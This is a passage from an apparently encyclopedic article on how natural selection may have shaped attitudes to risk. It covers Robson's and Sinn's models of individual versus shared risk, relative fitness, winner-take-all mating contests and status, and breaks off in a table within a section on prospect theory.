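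Suppose the foragers in the square-root example can have 4.5 units of food for certain instead of an even chance of one or nine. Those who eat alone should take the certain food, which gives them 2.12 offspring on average, against 2.00 for the gamble. But even in a pool of three independent hunters, the gamble gives 2.16 and is the better choice. Wherever pooling worked, selection should have favoured more tolerance of individual risk in getting food.

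Food sharing should have favoured more tolerance of individual risk, but not of shared risk. With the square-root conversion, joining a large pool lowers the best relative risk aversion towards food from one half to zero for individual risk, but leaves it at one for risk that hits the whole pool. Sharing therefore widens the gap between the two attitudes. Real pools were finite, so sharing could not remove all individual risk. Robson and Robalino put typical hunter-gatherer groups at about 30 people and expect the remaining risk to be small but possibly important. They also treat sharing as a way for adults to support the young.

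Pooling also weakens the reward for effort. A man who shares equally with nine others keeps only a tenth of any extra meat, so he could be willing to take risks over where he hunts but reluctant to hunt at all, unless he gains something besides food. If hunters gain status from large kills, that alone could make them take more risks, so a preference for risky hunting would not by itself be evidence of pooling. Sharing meat also doesn't undo a fall or a snakebite, so the argument supports a greater willingness to risk catching nothing, but not to risk physical harm.

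## Economists derive utility functions from selection, 1996–2014

Economists use a utility function to describe how a hunter compares amounts of food when choosing between large, elusive prey and small, reliable prey. They traditionally take this function as given. Robson and Robalino call this approach "creationist" because it starts from reasonable-looking axioms without explaining where preferences came from. Since the 1980s, a few economists have asked why selection would produce creatures that choose as if they had a utility function, and what shape that function would have.

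### Inherited values and local knowledge

Robson argued in 2001 that giving animals only fixed responses, as selection could in principle do, fails when situations are new. How much berries or fish add to a forager's number of offspring may stay much the same for thousands of generations, but the best place to find them can change within weeks. Selection can therefore fix how much a forager values each food, but the forager has to learn the local odds of finding it. A utility function suits this division because it gives each outcome a value and works with whatever probabilities the individual observes.

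The economist Kenneth Binmore compared the arrangement to a firm whose owner sets the manager's rewards but leaves daily decisions to the manager, who knows the business better. The comparison is only about who has which information, since nothing in biology corresponds to an owner with plans.

Some animals learn local odds very well. In a 1978 experiment by John Krebs, Alex Kacelnik and Peter Taylor, great tits chose between two options with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food at first to find out which option was better, and still got within 5 per cent of the theoretical maximum.

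An animal could instead judge its options by the number of offspring they yield, but it would have far too little evidence. In an example from Robson and Robalino, option A yields two offspring with probability two thirds and one with probability one third, and option B has the opposite odds. An animal that tries each option once, picks the one that yielded more and chooses at random after a tie will settle on B a third of the time. It then averages about 1.56 offspring, while an animal born preferring A averages 1.67. If the risk is individual and the two types start out equally common, the type born preferring A is about twice as numerous after ten generations.

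An animal also needs fewer inborn values than inborn responses to make the same choices. With 100 possible foods, it would need 4,950 responses to cover every pair, but only 100 values to rank them all.

In people, feelings seem to supply some of these values. In 1997, Antoine Bechara and colleagues asked participants to draw cards from four decks. Two decks gave small gains and occasional moderate losses. The other two gave larger gains, but their occasional losses were so large that players lost on average. Healthy participants began to avoid the losing decks before they could explain why, and skin measurements showed an unconscious reaction against those decks. Participants with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex showed no such reaction, and kept choosing the losing decks even after they understood why those decks were worse.

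This suggests that emotional responses guide choice, but it does not suggest that they track numbers of offspring. Vromen objects that Robson's scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other evolutionary work on behaviour. For example, if people rely on many specialised mechanisms and rules of thumb, a single utility function may describe them poorly.

### From food to offspring

In *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, Robson (1996) worked out what selection implies for gambles over resources. Let ψ(x) be the average number of offspring of an individual that obtains an amount x of resources. With diminishing returns, ψ is concave, so its graph flattens as x increases.

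If the environment is fixed and each individual has its own luck, a gamble that yields x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on multiplies a large type in each generation by

Σ qₖ ψ(xₖ).

This is the formula for expected utility, with ψ as the utility function. The fastest-growing type therefore chooses in line with expected utility theory, although the derivation includes no assumptions about reasoning or consistency. This type avoids gambles over food where ψ is concave and seeks them where ψ curves upwards, as it may just below a starvation threshold. Even when types start with few members and might die out, the type with the most expected offspring prevails as long as the population as a whole survives.

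Selection can favour an attitude to risk that varies with conditions, because ψ can vary with them. Suppose the small birds that choose between a steady and a variable patch need 290 seeds in half of all generations and 310 in the other half, depending on the cold. The geometric mean of survival over generations is 37 per cent for a type that always uses the steady patch, 48 per cent for one that always uses the variable patch, and 56 per cent for one whose members can read the temperature and switch patches. Robson and Robalino call this responsiveness "plasticity" and show in general that a type that adjusts its attitude to a reliable signal outgrows types that do not.

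Robson's criterion for mixed risks extends this to an environment whose state varies and is the same for everyone. If state s has probability πₛ, the long-run growth rate is

Σₛ πₛ ln(Σₖ qₖₛ ψ(xₖₛ)).

The inner sum averages over individual luck. Okasha points out that purely shared risk also leads to expected utility, but with ln ψ as the utility function instead of ψ. When a type faces both kinds of risk, no utility function that depends only on an individual's own resources or offspring gives the right ranking.

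The rabbits that toss a coin for their coat colour show why. A white rabbit and a coin-tossing rabbit each have an even chance of one or three offspring, so any utility function over a rabbit's own offspring must value the two gambles equally. But in the long run the white type multiplies by 1.73 per generation and the coin-tossing type by 2.

### How a gamble with worse odds can win

Selection can even favour a gamble that looks worse when judged only by the probabilities of different offspring numbers. Suppose one type takes a shared gamble on 2 or 0.5 offspring, while another takes an individual gamble on 1.9 or 0.45, both at even odds. The first gamble stochastically dominates the second, meaning that its chance of yielding at least any given number of offspring is never lower and sometimes higher. Anyone who cared only about having as many offspring as possible would take the first gamble.

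But the shared gamblers' long-run growth factor is √(2 × 0.5) = 1, and the individual gamblers' is (1.9 + 0.45)/2 = 1.175. If the two types start out equal in number, the individual gamblers multiply about 25-fold in 20 generations, and the shared gamblers are ahead in 13 per cent of histories. After 100 generations, the shared gamblers are ahead in about 1 per cent. The two types would grow equally fast if both outcomes of the individual gamble were a fifth lower than those of the shared one, at 1.6 and 0.4.

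Robson compares a shared gamble that yields nine offspring or one, at equal odds, with an individual gamble that yields 8.5 or one. The growth factor is 3 for the shared gamble and 4.75 for the individual one. The individual gamble would still have the higher growth factor if its larger payoff were just over five offspring.

Even so, some members should take the shared gamble. In the first example, the best type would have about 16 per cent of its members taking it and the other 84 per cent taking the gamble with the worse odds. That type would grow by a factor of 1.181, slightly more than 1.175.

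A catastrophe can create an even larger gap between the effect on an individual's chance of dying and the effect on a type's growth. Robson and Robalino consider one that strikes in 1 per cent of years and leaves 3 per cent of the population alive. It adds about one percentage point to an individual's yearly chance of dying, but it lowers the population's long-run growth rate by about 3.5 percentage points a year, because 0.01 × ln 0.03 is about −0.035. They use this difference to explain part of people's preference for earlier rewards over later ones.

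Okasha concludes that selection can favour creatures that violate the independence axiom, the most disputed condition behind expected utility. The axiom requires that someone who prefers one gamble to another keeps that preference if both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble. Someone who obeys it never picks a stochastically dominated gamble, but selection can favour picking one. Whether violating the axiom makes these creatures irrational depends on what they care about. Philip Curry showed in 2001 that expected utility still works if utility depends on an individual's offspring relative to the rest of the population, though Okasha doubts that most organisms could keep track of this.

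### Sinn's proof that logarithmic utility dominates

In *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences* (2003), Sinn concluded that selection favours people who obey the axioms of expected utility, including independence, and whose utility is the logarithm of their number of offspring. This seems to contradict Robson's conclusion.

Sinn distinguishes two standards of evolutionary success for a rule of choice. A rule has the highest "selective quality" if its followers almost certainly outnumber those of any other rule in the long run, though the others may remain a large minority. It is "selectively dominant" if the ratio of other rules' followers to its own also approaches zero. Sinn knew of no proof that logarithmic utility is selectively dominant, and provided one.

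A competition between two types illustrates the proof. Members of the cautious type always leave 1.1 offspring each, while the gamblers share the same luck in each generation and leave either 2 or 0.5 each, with equal probability. Sinn measures the cautious type's lead by the logarithm of the ratio of its population to the gamblers'. The lead grows by an average of ln 1.1, or about 0.095, per generation, with a variance of about 0.48. If the populations start out equal, the lead after T independent generations has an average of about 0.095T and a variance of about 0.48T.

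The next step uses Chebyshev's inequality. It states that the chance of a quantity straying from its average by a given distance or more is at most its variance divided by the square of that distance. The gamblers can be ahead only if the lead falls short of its average by at least 0.095T, and the chance of that is at most

0.48T/(0.095T)² ≈ 53/T.

This upper bound is about 5 per cent after 1,000 generations. The true chance is less than one in 100,000, but the bound is enough for the proof because it falls to zero as T increases.

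This shows only that the cautious type ends up larger. To prove that the gamblers vanish, Sinn sets a target that rises with time, such as a lead of 0.05T. By the same inequality, the chance of missing it is at most about 234/T, which also falls to zero as T grows. Whenever the cautious type meets the target, there are fewer than e^(−0.05T) gamblers for each of its members, a ratio that also falls to zero.

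The general proof replaces these numbers with any average advantage that stays above a fixed amount and any variance that stays below another. (Sinn states the limit on variance for the growth factors, but the proof works only if the limit is assumed for their logarithms.) The gambles on offer may change from one generation to the next, which makes the result somewhat more general than Gillespie's from 1973. Gillespie had already shown that the share of the type with the higher geometric mean approaches one.

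Sinn excludes gambles that might wipe out a type. A type that accepts the same chance of extinction in every generation will almost certainly die out eventually, however fast it grows, so survival takes absolute priority over growth. Logarithmic utility also gives survival this priority, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Dominance in this sense may take arbitrarily many generations. If the average advantage were a tenth as large, with the same variance, it would take 100 times as many generations to get the same assurance from Chebyshev's inequality. The proof also compares types by the single growth factor that each type's members produce through their choices. When some members of a type can play safe while others gamble, the best type maximises the average logarithm of its combined growth. Heller and Nehama's simulation showed that giving every member logarithmic utility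 may not achieve this.

Sinn and Robson disagree because Sinn assumes that all members of a type share the same outcome. Okasha writes that Sinn does not mention this limit, but Sinn's 2003 lecture states it. Sinn adds that people can be almost risk-neutral about independent risks if many others carry the same genes, and suggests that this might explain why humans and animals sometimes risk their lives for a community. The logarithmic rule is therefore the special case of Robson's criterion in which all risk is shared. The violations of expected utility that Robson describes appear when some of the risk is individual.

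### Risk aversion without diminishing returns

In Robson's model, aversion to risk in food can come from the shape of ψ or from shared risk. Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *The origin of risk aversion*, derived risk aversion from shared risk alone. They extended Brennan and Lo's model, in which individuals choose between two actions whose outcomes are numbers of offspring, so there is no conversion with diminishing returns. Selection produces risk aversion when reproductive risk is shared and risk neutrality when it is individual.

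*An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* gives a short derivation for individual risk. If the two actions yield μₐ and μ_b offspring on average, and a share f of the type chooses the first, the type grows by a factor of fμₐ + (1 − f)μ_b. This factor is highest when every member of the type chooses the action with the higher average.

Robson's criterion gives the same result if ψ is a straight line, so the contrast was not new. Zhang and colleagues also concluded that the degree of risk aversion and the utility function both depend on the statistical properties of reproduction. The gamble on one or nine offspring can illustrate this if each member's outcome follows a common coin with some probability and its own coin otherwise. The table shows the growth factor of a type whose members all gamble, and the relative risk aversion of a person who would value the gamble at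 that many offspring.

| Chance that a member's outcome follows the common coin | Long-run growth factor | Matching relative risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 0 |
| 25% | 4.90 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 4.58 | 0.22 |
| 75% | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 1 |

Risk aversion becomes strong only when most of the risk is shared. Even when half of all outcomes depend on the shared coin toss, the type should take the gamble unless it can have more than about 4.6 offspring for certain.

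Zhang and colleagues describe their implications as simple and general enough to apply across species, but these implications depend on large populations. In the simulations in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, risky preferences spread when more types competed in a finite population. The study suggests that risk aversion might still persist if it goes together with other useful traits.

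### How much is at stake

Even when risk is fully shared, the geometric mean matters much less if little is at stake. Fan, Tao and Li (2022), in *Evolutionary rationality of risk preference*, modelled this with an individual whose fitness is

W(1 − w) + wa,

where W is what the individual has already, a is the outcome of the gamble, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the gamble matters. The type with the highest geometric mean of total fitness wins. When w is close to 1, this is nearly the type with the highest geometric mean of a. When w is close to 0, it is nearly the type with the highest arithmetic mean of a.

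With W = 1, for example, a shared gamble on 1 or 9 is worth the same as a certain outcome of 3 if w is 1, about 3.5 if w is 0.5, and about 4.9 if w is 0.01. The value rises towards the arithmetic mean of 5 as w falls, because each result then changes fitness by only a small proportion, and multiplying small proportional changes together has nearly the same effect as adding them. Selection should therefore favour types that are cautious about shared risks that could ruin them and nearly neutral about trivial ones.

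Fan and colleagues use the model to explain the Allais paradox, a violation of the independence axiom. In a version that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested, people first chose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The certain sum was chosen by 82 per cent. They then chose between a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, and 83 per cent took the second. The second problem simply removes a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 from both of the original options, so the axiom requires anyone who prefers the certain sum in the first problem to prefer the 34 per cent chance of $2,400 in the second. Okasha notes that rats violate the axiom in a broadly similar way.

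In the model, a person with $14,000 makes the typical first choice if w is above 0.843 and the typical second choice if w is below it, so no single value produces both. Fan and colleagues interpret w as the attention people give to a decision, and suggest that they give more to the first. The step from selection to attention is an assumption, and without a separate measure of attention, the model can fit the paradox but not predict it. The threshold is also very high, since at w = 0.843 a person with $14,000 chooses like someone with logarithmic utility and only about $2,600.

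### From offspring to money

These models rank gambles by their effect on numbers of offspring, so they have implications for money only if we know how money affects reproduction. Sinn assumes that the number of surviving offspring is proportional to wealth, following Thomas Malthus's argument that resources limit population. Under shared risk, this gives logarithmic utility for wealth. Some other assumptions lead to the same ranking of gambles. For example, if the number of offspring were proportional to the square root of wealth, utility would be ln √x = ½ ln x, which ranks gambles in the same way as ln x.

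Sinn's argument supports a relative risk aversion of one at moderate wealth. When wealth is very high, Sinn notes, fertility may limit the number of children before resources do. Further gains then matter less, and relative risk aversion should rise above one. The economist Kenneth Arrow had conjectured that it increases with wealth, from below one to above one. Sinn's argument supports the higher values among the rich, but not the lower values that Arrow expected among the poor.

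For individual risks to money, the attitude that selection favours depends on how wealth converts into offspring. If offspring are proportional to wealth, selection favours risk neutrality. Sinn suggests that this may help explain why most individual risks to wealth remain uninsured, alongside the usual explanation that insurers know less about the risks than their customers do. But many people insure their homes against fire, which usually strikes one household at a time. Diminishing returns, where each extra unit of wealth adds fewer offspring than the last, can account for this, so willingness to buy insurance is not evidence that ancestors faced shared risk.

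Logarithmic utility also doesn't explain caution about small sums. A person with $100,000 and logarithmic utility would pay only about five cents to avoid winning or losing $100 on a coin toss. If people pay much more than that, there must be another reason, perhaps how they perceive gains and losses.

Sinn noticed that logarithmic utility resembles the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, under which the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, but could not say whether the two had a common cause. The models of selection predict that it should matter to people whether others share the outcome of a risk. It would not matter if people were cautious about money only because they perceived amounts logarithmically.

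In a 2014 statement from MIT Sloan, Lo argues that large shared financial shocks can make people more risk-averse over time. Genetic selection is an unlikely cause, because a market crash takes days or months and investors do not have fewer children in proportion to their losses. Imitation of successful investors, or the bankruptcy of reckless ones, could work fast enough, but it does not follow from the model of reproduction that either does.

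Logarithmic utility for money can also be justified without biology. Sinn cites work from the 1950s and 1960s by John Kelly, Henry Latané and Leo Breiman on gamblers and investors who repeatedly reinvest their winnings. Their wealth multiplies with each bet as a population does with each generation, so maximising the average logarithm of wealth almost certainly leaves them richer in the long run. An investor who reinvests everything could therefore have good reason to use logarithmic utility even if nobody else shared the risk and no ancestor had ever faced it.

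## Selection on relative success, status and risk-taking

Under natural selection, an individual's success depends on how everyone else does, whereas an investor who reinvests everything can ignore how other people's bets turn out. Two lines of research on risk start from this fact about selection. One compares an individual's number of offspring with the population average, and explains why selection favours mixed choices under shared risk. The other studies contests for rank or mates, where the resources an animal needs to breed depend on what its rivals have. Such contests can reward gambling even when each animal's risk is independent of the others'.

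### Offspring as a share of the next generation

*Formal Darwinism* illustrates the first idea by comparing two populations. Adding one offspring to a population of ten is a gain of 10 per cent, while adding 1,000 to a population of a million is a gain of only 0.1 per cent. Relative fitness, the measure Grafen's argument applied to the rabbits, reflects this difference. Under shared risk, the average number of offspring is low in bad years, so a child born in a bad year makes up a larger share of the next generation and adds more to its parent's relative fitness.

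In the earlier example, individuals choose between two offspring for certain and a shared gamble on one or five, and the type grows fastest if two thirds of its members gamble. The table shows the average relative fitness of each choice, depending on what the rest of the population does.

| Share of the population that gambles | Relative fitness from gambling | Relative fitness from the sure two |
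|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Half | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Two thirds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.20 |

Gambling has higher relative fitness than taking the sure two when too few members gamble, and lower relative fitness when too many do. The two choices have equal relative fitness only at the mixture that maximises growth.

This is no coincidence. Let p(s) be the probability of state s of the environment, d(a, s) the number of offspring that action a yields in that state, and r(s) the population average. The long-run growth rate is the sum of p(s) ln r(s) over all states. Now suppose a small share ε of the population, drawn evenly from everyone, switches to action a. The average in state s changes by the proportion ε[d(a, s)/r(s) − 1]. A small proportional change in a number changes its logarithm by the same amount, so growth changes by

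ε[Σ p(s) d(a, s)/r(s) − 1].

The sum is the average relative fitness of action a. If it is above 1 for an action, more members should take that action. At the best mixture, it equals 1 for every action in use and is no higher than 1 for any other. John McNamara proved in 1995 that a mixture is optimal exactly when it meets this condition. Grafen, the economist Philip Curry and the geneticist H. Allen Orr later developed the relative-fitness interpretation.

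The same condition can also be expressed using distorted probabilities. Okasha explains that McNamara's optimal type maximises its average number of offspring when each state's probability is divided by the population's average number of offspring in that state, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. When two thirds gamble, the population averages 4 offspring in good generations and 4/3 in bad ones, so the bad state's weight rises from one half to three quarters. With these weights, the gamble averages ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 1 = 2 offspring, the same as the sure option.

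McNamara's proof assumes that mutation can produce every mixture of the available actions, which Grafen calls untrue but often reasonable. Suppose instead that the only possible types always gamble or always play safe. A rare safe type among gamblers has an average relative fitness of 1.2, but its numbers relative to theirs multiply by 0.4 or 2 with equal probability. The geometric mean of these is 0.89, so the safe type dwindles. A type whose members play safe only one time in ten would spread, because its relative numbers multiply by 0.94 or 1.1, a geometric mean of about 1.02. An action's high relative fitness shows which way a population should shift its mixture, but a type that always takes that action may not spread.

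Grafen also uses relative fitness to criticise the term "bet-hedging" as a description of what individuals do. A parent might divide its effort between offspring that survive only in wet conditions and offspring that survive only in dry ones. If the two conditions are equally likely, an even split is best and gives the parent the same number of survivors every time. Another parent might toss a coin to decide whether to put a quarter or three quarters of its effort into the wet-weather offspring. This parent's number of survivors varies, but its type does just as well in a large population because the members' coin tosses average out. The variance that matters is in the type's total number of survivors, and Grafen objects that a type doesn't make decisions.

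### What an individual would need to know

When fitness is relative, a choice between gambles becomes a game, because the best action depends on what others choose. In *Decision making under uncertainty and the evolution of interdependent preferences*, Curry (2001) considered individuals who care about their number of offspring relative to the population average, which economists call interdependent preferences. The resulting game has only one Nash equilibrium, a distribution of actions at which nobody gains by switching alone, and selection favours that distribution.

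To play this game well, an individual needs to know how many others are gambling and how they fare in each state. Heller and Nehama consider this implausible for most of the human past, which is partly why they proposed varied degrees of risk aversion instead. Also, both actions are equally good at equilibrium, so an individual has no reason to choose them in the right proportions. Something else must maintain the mixture, such as an inherited tendency to choose at random with set probabilities.

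However, relative fitness still works well as a measure when individuals gain new information. Grafen cites a 1995 result by Patsy Haccou and Yoh Iwasa that selection favours maximising expected relative fitness given whatever partial information individuals have about coming conditions. An animal that sees a sign of a harsh winter can revise the odds and apply the same rule.

### Does this make the choices rational?

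Relative fitness seems to explain why selection in Robson's example favours an individual gamble on either 8.5 offspring or one over a shared gamble on either nine or one. If everyone else takes the shared gamble, a person who switches to the individual gamble averages 4.75 offspring whether the population average is nine or one. Their relative fitness averages about 2.6, so someone who cares about relative numbers should switch. If everyone else has already switched, the shared gamble becomes slightly better, with a relative fitness of about 1.05. In the best mixture, about 7 per cent of the population takes the shared gamble.

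Okasha explains that Curry's defence of expected utility theory does not contradict Robson's argument against it, because Robson measures the prizes in number of offspring and Curry in number of offspring relative to the average. But describing outcomes in more detail can make many apparently irrational choices consistent, so Curry's defence depends on whether individuals care about relative numbers.

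Okasha compares the problem to a one-off prisoner's dilemma between relatives, where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Selection may favour cooperation here because relatives share genes. It seems to have done so by making people care about their kin, which makes cooperation rational for them, rather than by making them cooperate against their own interests. Caring about relative fitness would reconcile selection and rationality in the same way, if animals could keep track of one another's offspring, which Okasha doubts.

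Grafen's argument concerns which quantity an individual's behaviour maximises once selection has shaped it, as a biologist might work out by observing from outside. It does not depend on what animals can track. An animal that chooses at random through an inherited mechanism can maximise relative fitness without representing it, but that does not give the animal a reason for its choice.

The philosophical exchange started with *Rational Choice, Risk Aversion, And Evolution* (Okasha 2007), which compared how rational choice theory and evolutionary theory treat risk. Schulz replied in *Risky business* (2008), which discussed what evolutionary theory has to do with human attitudes to risk. Schulz (2014) then examined when fitness and utility can be linked. In a later book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha also asks whether evolutionarily optimal behaviour should conform to the norms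 of rational choice.

Okasha argues that evolution resembles non-expected utility theories more closely than expected utility theory. In many of these theories, a person multiplies utilities by decision weights that can differ from the true probabilities, and McNamara's distorted probabilities have the same mathematical form. But McNamara's weights depend on how well the whole population does in each state, while decision weights usually depend on the person's own prizes and their probabilities. If a person's worst outcome comes in a year when everyone else thrives, McNamara's formula gives it less weight than its probability.

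### Thresholds for finding a mate

Competition for mates can favor gambling over resources. If only the richest or strongest find mates, a little more wealth can mean many more offspring, so a gamble over wealth can raise an individual's average number of offspring. Selection on relative fitness, in the sense used so far, does not by itself favor gambling on individual risks, because one animal's luck barely changes the average in a large population.

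Paul Rubin and Chris Paul proposed a simple model in 1979, in which a man needs a certain income to attract one mate and much more to attract a second. Suppose the thresholds are 10 and 30, and each man can take an even bet to win or lose 3. A man with an income of 8 has no mate, but the bet gives him an even chance of one. A man with 11 has one mate and risks losing her for no gain. A man with 28 has one mate, whom he keeps even if he loses the bet, and he attracts a second if he wins. The men with 8 and 28 should therefore bet, and the man with 11 should not.

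Collins, Baer and Weber, in *Evolutionary Biology in Economics*, note that all three men are risk-neutral about mates, which are what count in the model. They appear to seek or avoid risk only when their choices are measured in income. Robson summarises the model's main prediction as risk-taking by young, poor men, who have nothing to lose. The logic is similar to that of a hungry bird at dusk, except that rivals as well as biology can set the men's threshold.

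Robson made this dependence explicit in a 1996 model of polygyny, in which each woman chooses a man by the share of his wealth that she would receive. If women can get a share of 10 elsewhere, a man needs wealth of 10 to attract one wife and 20 to attract two. When other men grow richer, women can get a larger share elsewhere, so he needs more wealth to attract each wife. *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) describes men in this model as choosing very risky lotteries, if they choose any.

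### When only the top tenth reproduce

Suppose that in a large population, the tenth of animals that collect the most food have ten offspring each and the rest have none. Cautious animals collect 100 units of food on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Gamblers collect 95 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Both amounts follow a bell curve, and each animal's luck is independent of the others'.

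If nearly everyone is cautious, an animal needs about 113 units to be in the top tenth. A gambler reaches this 19 per cent of the time and so averages 1.87 offspring, compared with 1 for a cautious animal. If nearly everyone gambles, the cutoff rises to about 121. A cautious animal reaches it only 2 per cent of the time and averages 0.2 offspring. If gamblers start as 1 per cent of the population, they become the majority after seven generations.

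The result depends on how selective the contest is. In the next table, each successful animal has just enough offspring to keep the population the same size.

| Share of the population that reproduces | Average offspring of a rare gambler among cautious animals | Average offspring of a rare cautious animal among gamblers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.87 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 1.26 | 0.59 |
| 30% | 1.01 | 0.97 |
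| 50% | 0.80 | 1.38 |

An animal of either type has a 31 per cent chance of collecting more than 105 units. Gamblers are more likely than cautious animals to exceed any higher threshold and less likely to exceed any lower one. Selection therefore favours gambling, despite its lower mean, whenever fewer than about 31 per cent of the population reproduce.

The gamblers need separate luck to take over. If they all shared one draw while they were still rare, they would all miss the cutoff in about four generations out of five, and the first miss would wipe them out. The population does not benefit when gamblers with separate luck take over, because average offspring stays at one while average food falls from 100 to 95.

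### Small contests and large ones

Dekel and Scotchmer examined the common belief that winner-take-all contests always favour risk-takers. In their main model, a very large population splits at random into groups of equal size. Each animal draws an outcome from its inherited gamble, and the animal with the highest outcome in each group leaves all of that group's offspring.

In one of their examples, a sure outcome of 1 competes with a gamble that has the same mean but yields 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise. In pairs, the sure outcome beats the gamble two times out of three, so caution spreads. Under their formula, caution also spreads in groups of three, but with groups of four the population settles at about 72 per cent gamblers, and with groups of five or more the gamblers take over. This is because a larger group is more likely to contain a lucky gambler, who beats everyone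 who took the sure outcome.

But even in pairs, some gambles beat a sure thing. A gamble that yields 1.5 two thirds of the time and nothing otherwise has a mean of 1, and it beats a sure 1 in two contests out of three. But it loses more often than not to the gamble on 2.5. Each of the three options therefore beats one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no single attitude to risk is best in pairs.

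Dekel and Scotchmer prove that, in large groups, selection favours a gamble with the best chances of very high outcomes, almost regardless of its lower outcomes. They call this tail dominance. The result weakens if the whole population enters a single contest. Suppose one type draws 1 or 2 and another draws 0 or 2, all at even odds. The first type has the better gamble, and it takes over when there are many separate groups. In one huge contest, however, somebody almost certainly draws a 2, so the winner comes from those tied at the top and the lower outcomes hardly matter. With occasional mutation, the population switches back and forth between the types and spends about half its time as each. A type does prevail in one huge contest if it can reach outcomes that the other cannot.

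### Status as a motive

People may also value rank for its own sake. In 1948 the economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage tried to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. They proposed a utility function that flattens at low wealth, steepens in the middle and flattens again at the top. Awkwardly, this function implies that people of middling wealth should take large gambles until hardly anyone is left in the middle.

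Robson (1992), in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk*, obtained the same shape by assuming that people value wealth both directly and for the status it gives them. A middle class can then persist. One explanation is that a little extra wealth gains the most rank where many people have similar amounts, so as gamblers leave the middle, moving through it gains less rank. If everyone's wealth doubles, the gambles people want may also double, whereas in Friedman and Savage's model people would eventually become too rich to want them. Robson also found that the outcome may be inefficient, because people who rise in rank push others down without bearing that loss themselves.

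A concern with status need not be inborn. Robson discusses a model by Harold Cole, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite in which people care only about ordinary consumption, but richer people marry richer partners. People then care about relative wealth because it helps them marry a richer partner, and changing the marriage market would change their attitudes to risk even if their basic preferences stayed the same.

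Inequality can increase or reduce gambling in these models, depending on what is unequal. Hopkins (2012), in *Inequality and Risk-Taking Behaviour*, builds on work by Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Iván Werning, who found that people about to compete for status gamble more when their starting wealth is more equal. Hopkins (2017) confirms this but also finds that people gamble more when prizes are more unequal. Contestants with similar wealth can overtake many rivals with a small win, and a larger gap between prizes makes overtaking more valuable.

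Those who are behind may even accept a bet that loses money on average. In the model in Rtischev's *Risk-Bearing in a Winner-Take-All Contest*, the players who are ahead respond by gambling too, to defend their lead, although those who are behind usually make the larger bets.

### Evidence on rank, mating and risk

Hopkins cites evidence that people who are behind in sport and finance take more risk. This supports the idea that contests give those who are behind a reason to take risks, but it is weak evidence that evolution shaped this behaviour, since a losing team can work out that it needs to take risks. Hopkins also cites higher risk-taking in more unequal countries, but this is hard to interpret because an unequal country may have both unequal starting positions and unequal prizes, which have opposite effects on risk-taking in the model.

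Hill and Buss (2010), in *Risk and relative social rank*, tested concern about rank more directly in an experiment with 239 participants. They predicted that people who normally prefer a sure gain would choose a riskier one when concerned about their position relative to others. The preference for sure gains reversed in the predicted areas of life. As in sport, though, participants may simply have noticed that a sure gain would leave them behind.

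A more distinctive prediction of the evolutionary models is that males should take more risks than females, because in many species a few males father most of the young. Dekel and Scotchmer cite research on elephant seals in which only 8.8 per cent of males bred during their lifetimes. Competition that selective would favour the gamblers in the bell-curve example. They also cite several studies in which men took more risks than women, and one in which chronic gamblers had unusually low levels of brain chemicals that regulate excitement.

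They describe this evidence as indirect at best. Connecting seals with people requires showing that the behaviour of winning males amounts to risk-taking, that it is heritable, and that humans inherited it from ancestors with similar contests. The study of chronic gamblers does not establish heritability, because years of gambling might affect brain chemistry. Group size also matters, because contests between two or three males need not favour risk-takers. Robson thinks that simple models of this kind exaggerate the difference between the sexes.

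Later research suggests that the sex difference is small in at least one standard test. In 2016 Antonio Filippin and Paolo Crosetto collected data from 54 replications of a task in which people choose between pairs of lotteries, with about 7,000 participants. Fewer than 10 per cent of the studies found a sex difference, and the pooled data showed only a negligible one. Other tasks show larger differences, especially those that offer a completely safe option, so the result partly depends on how researchers measure risk-taking.

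The evidence from experiments that tried to trigger a mating motive is weaker. Several studies had reported that men took more risks after seeing pictures of attractive women or reading romantic stories. In 2015, David Shanks and colleagues found strong signs that selective publication or analysis had inflated these results. They then ran eight studies with more than 1,600 participants, and none reproduced the effects. These findings remove what had looked like the most direct experimental support for the idea that mating competition slowly shaped inherited attitudes to risk, though they do not rule it out.

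## Evolutionary accounts of loss aversion and prospect theory, from 2007

A man who needs a certain income to find a wife may gamble just below that income and play safe just above it. Psychologists find similar reversals in students choosing between modest sums, who avoid or seek a gamble depending on whether its outcomes look like gains or losses. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described such choices in prospect theory, which they published in 1979 and extended in 1992. They did not ask why people choose this way, and since 2007 several researchers have tried to derive the patterns from natural selection.

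### What prospect theory describes

Under prospect theory, people value changes from a reference point instead of their final wealth. The reference point is usually what they have now, but wording can move it. McDermott, Fowler and Smirnov (2008), in *On the Evolutionary Origin of Prospect Theory Preferences*, mention a study of medical choices in which people avoided risk more when the same odds were given as chances of living than as chances of dying.

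The value of a change follows an S-shaped curve. It flattens as gains grow, which makes people cautious about gains, and as losses grow, which makes them willing to gamble to avoid a loss. Loss aversion means that the curve is steeper for losses than for gains, so losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases. People also replace each probability with a decision weight, which is too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones.

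Together these features produce the "fourfold pattern". The table shows the median sums that participants in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study treated as equivalent to four gambles.

| Gamble | Average outcome | Equivalent certain sum | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | +$5 | +$14 | Seeks risk |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | +$95 | +$78 | Avoids risk |
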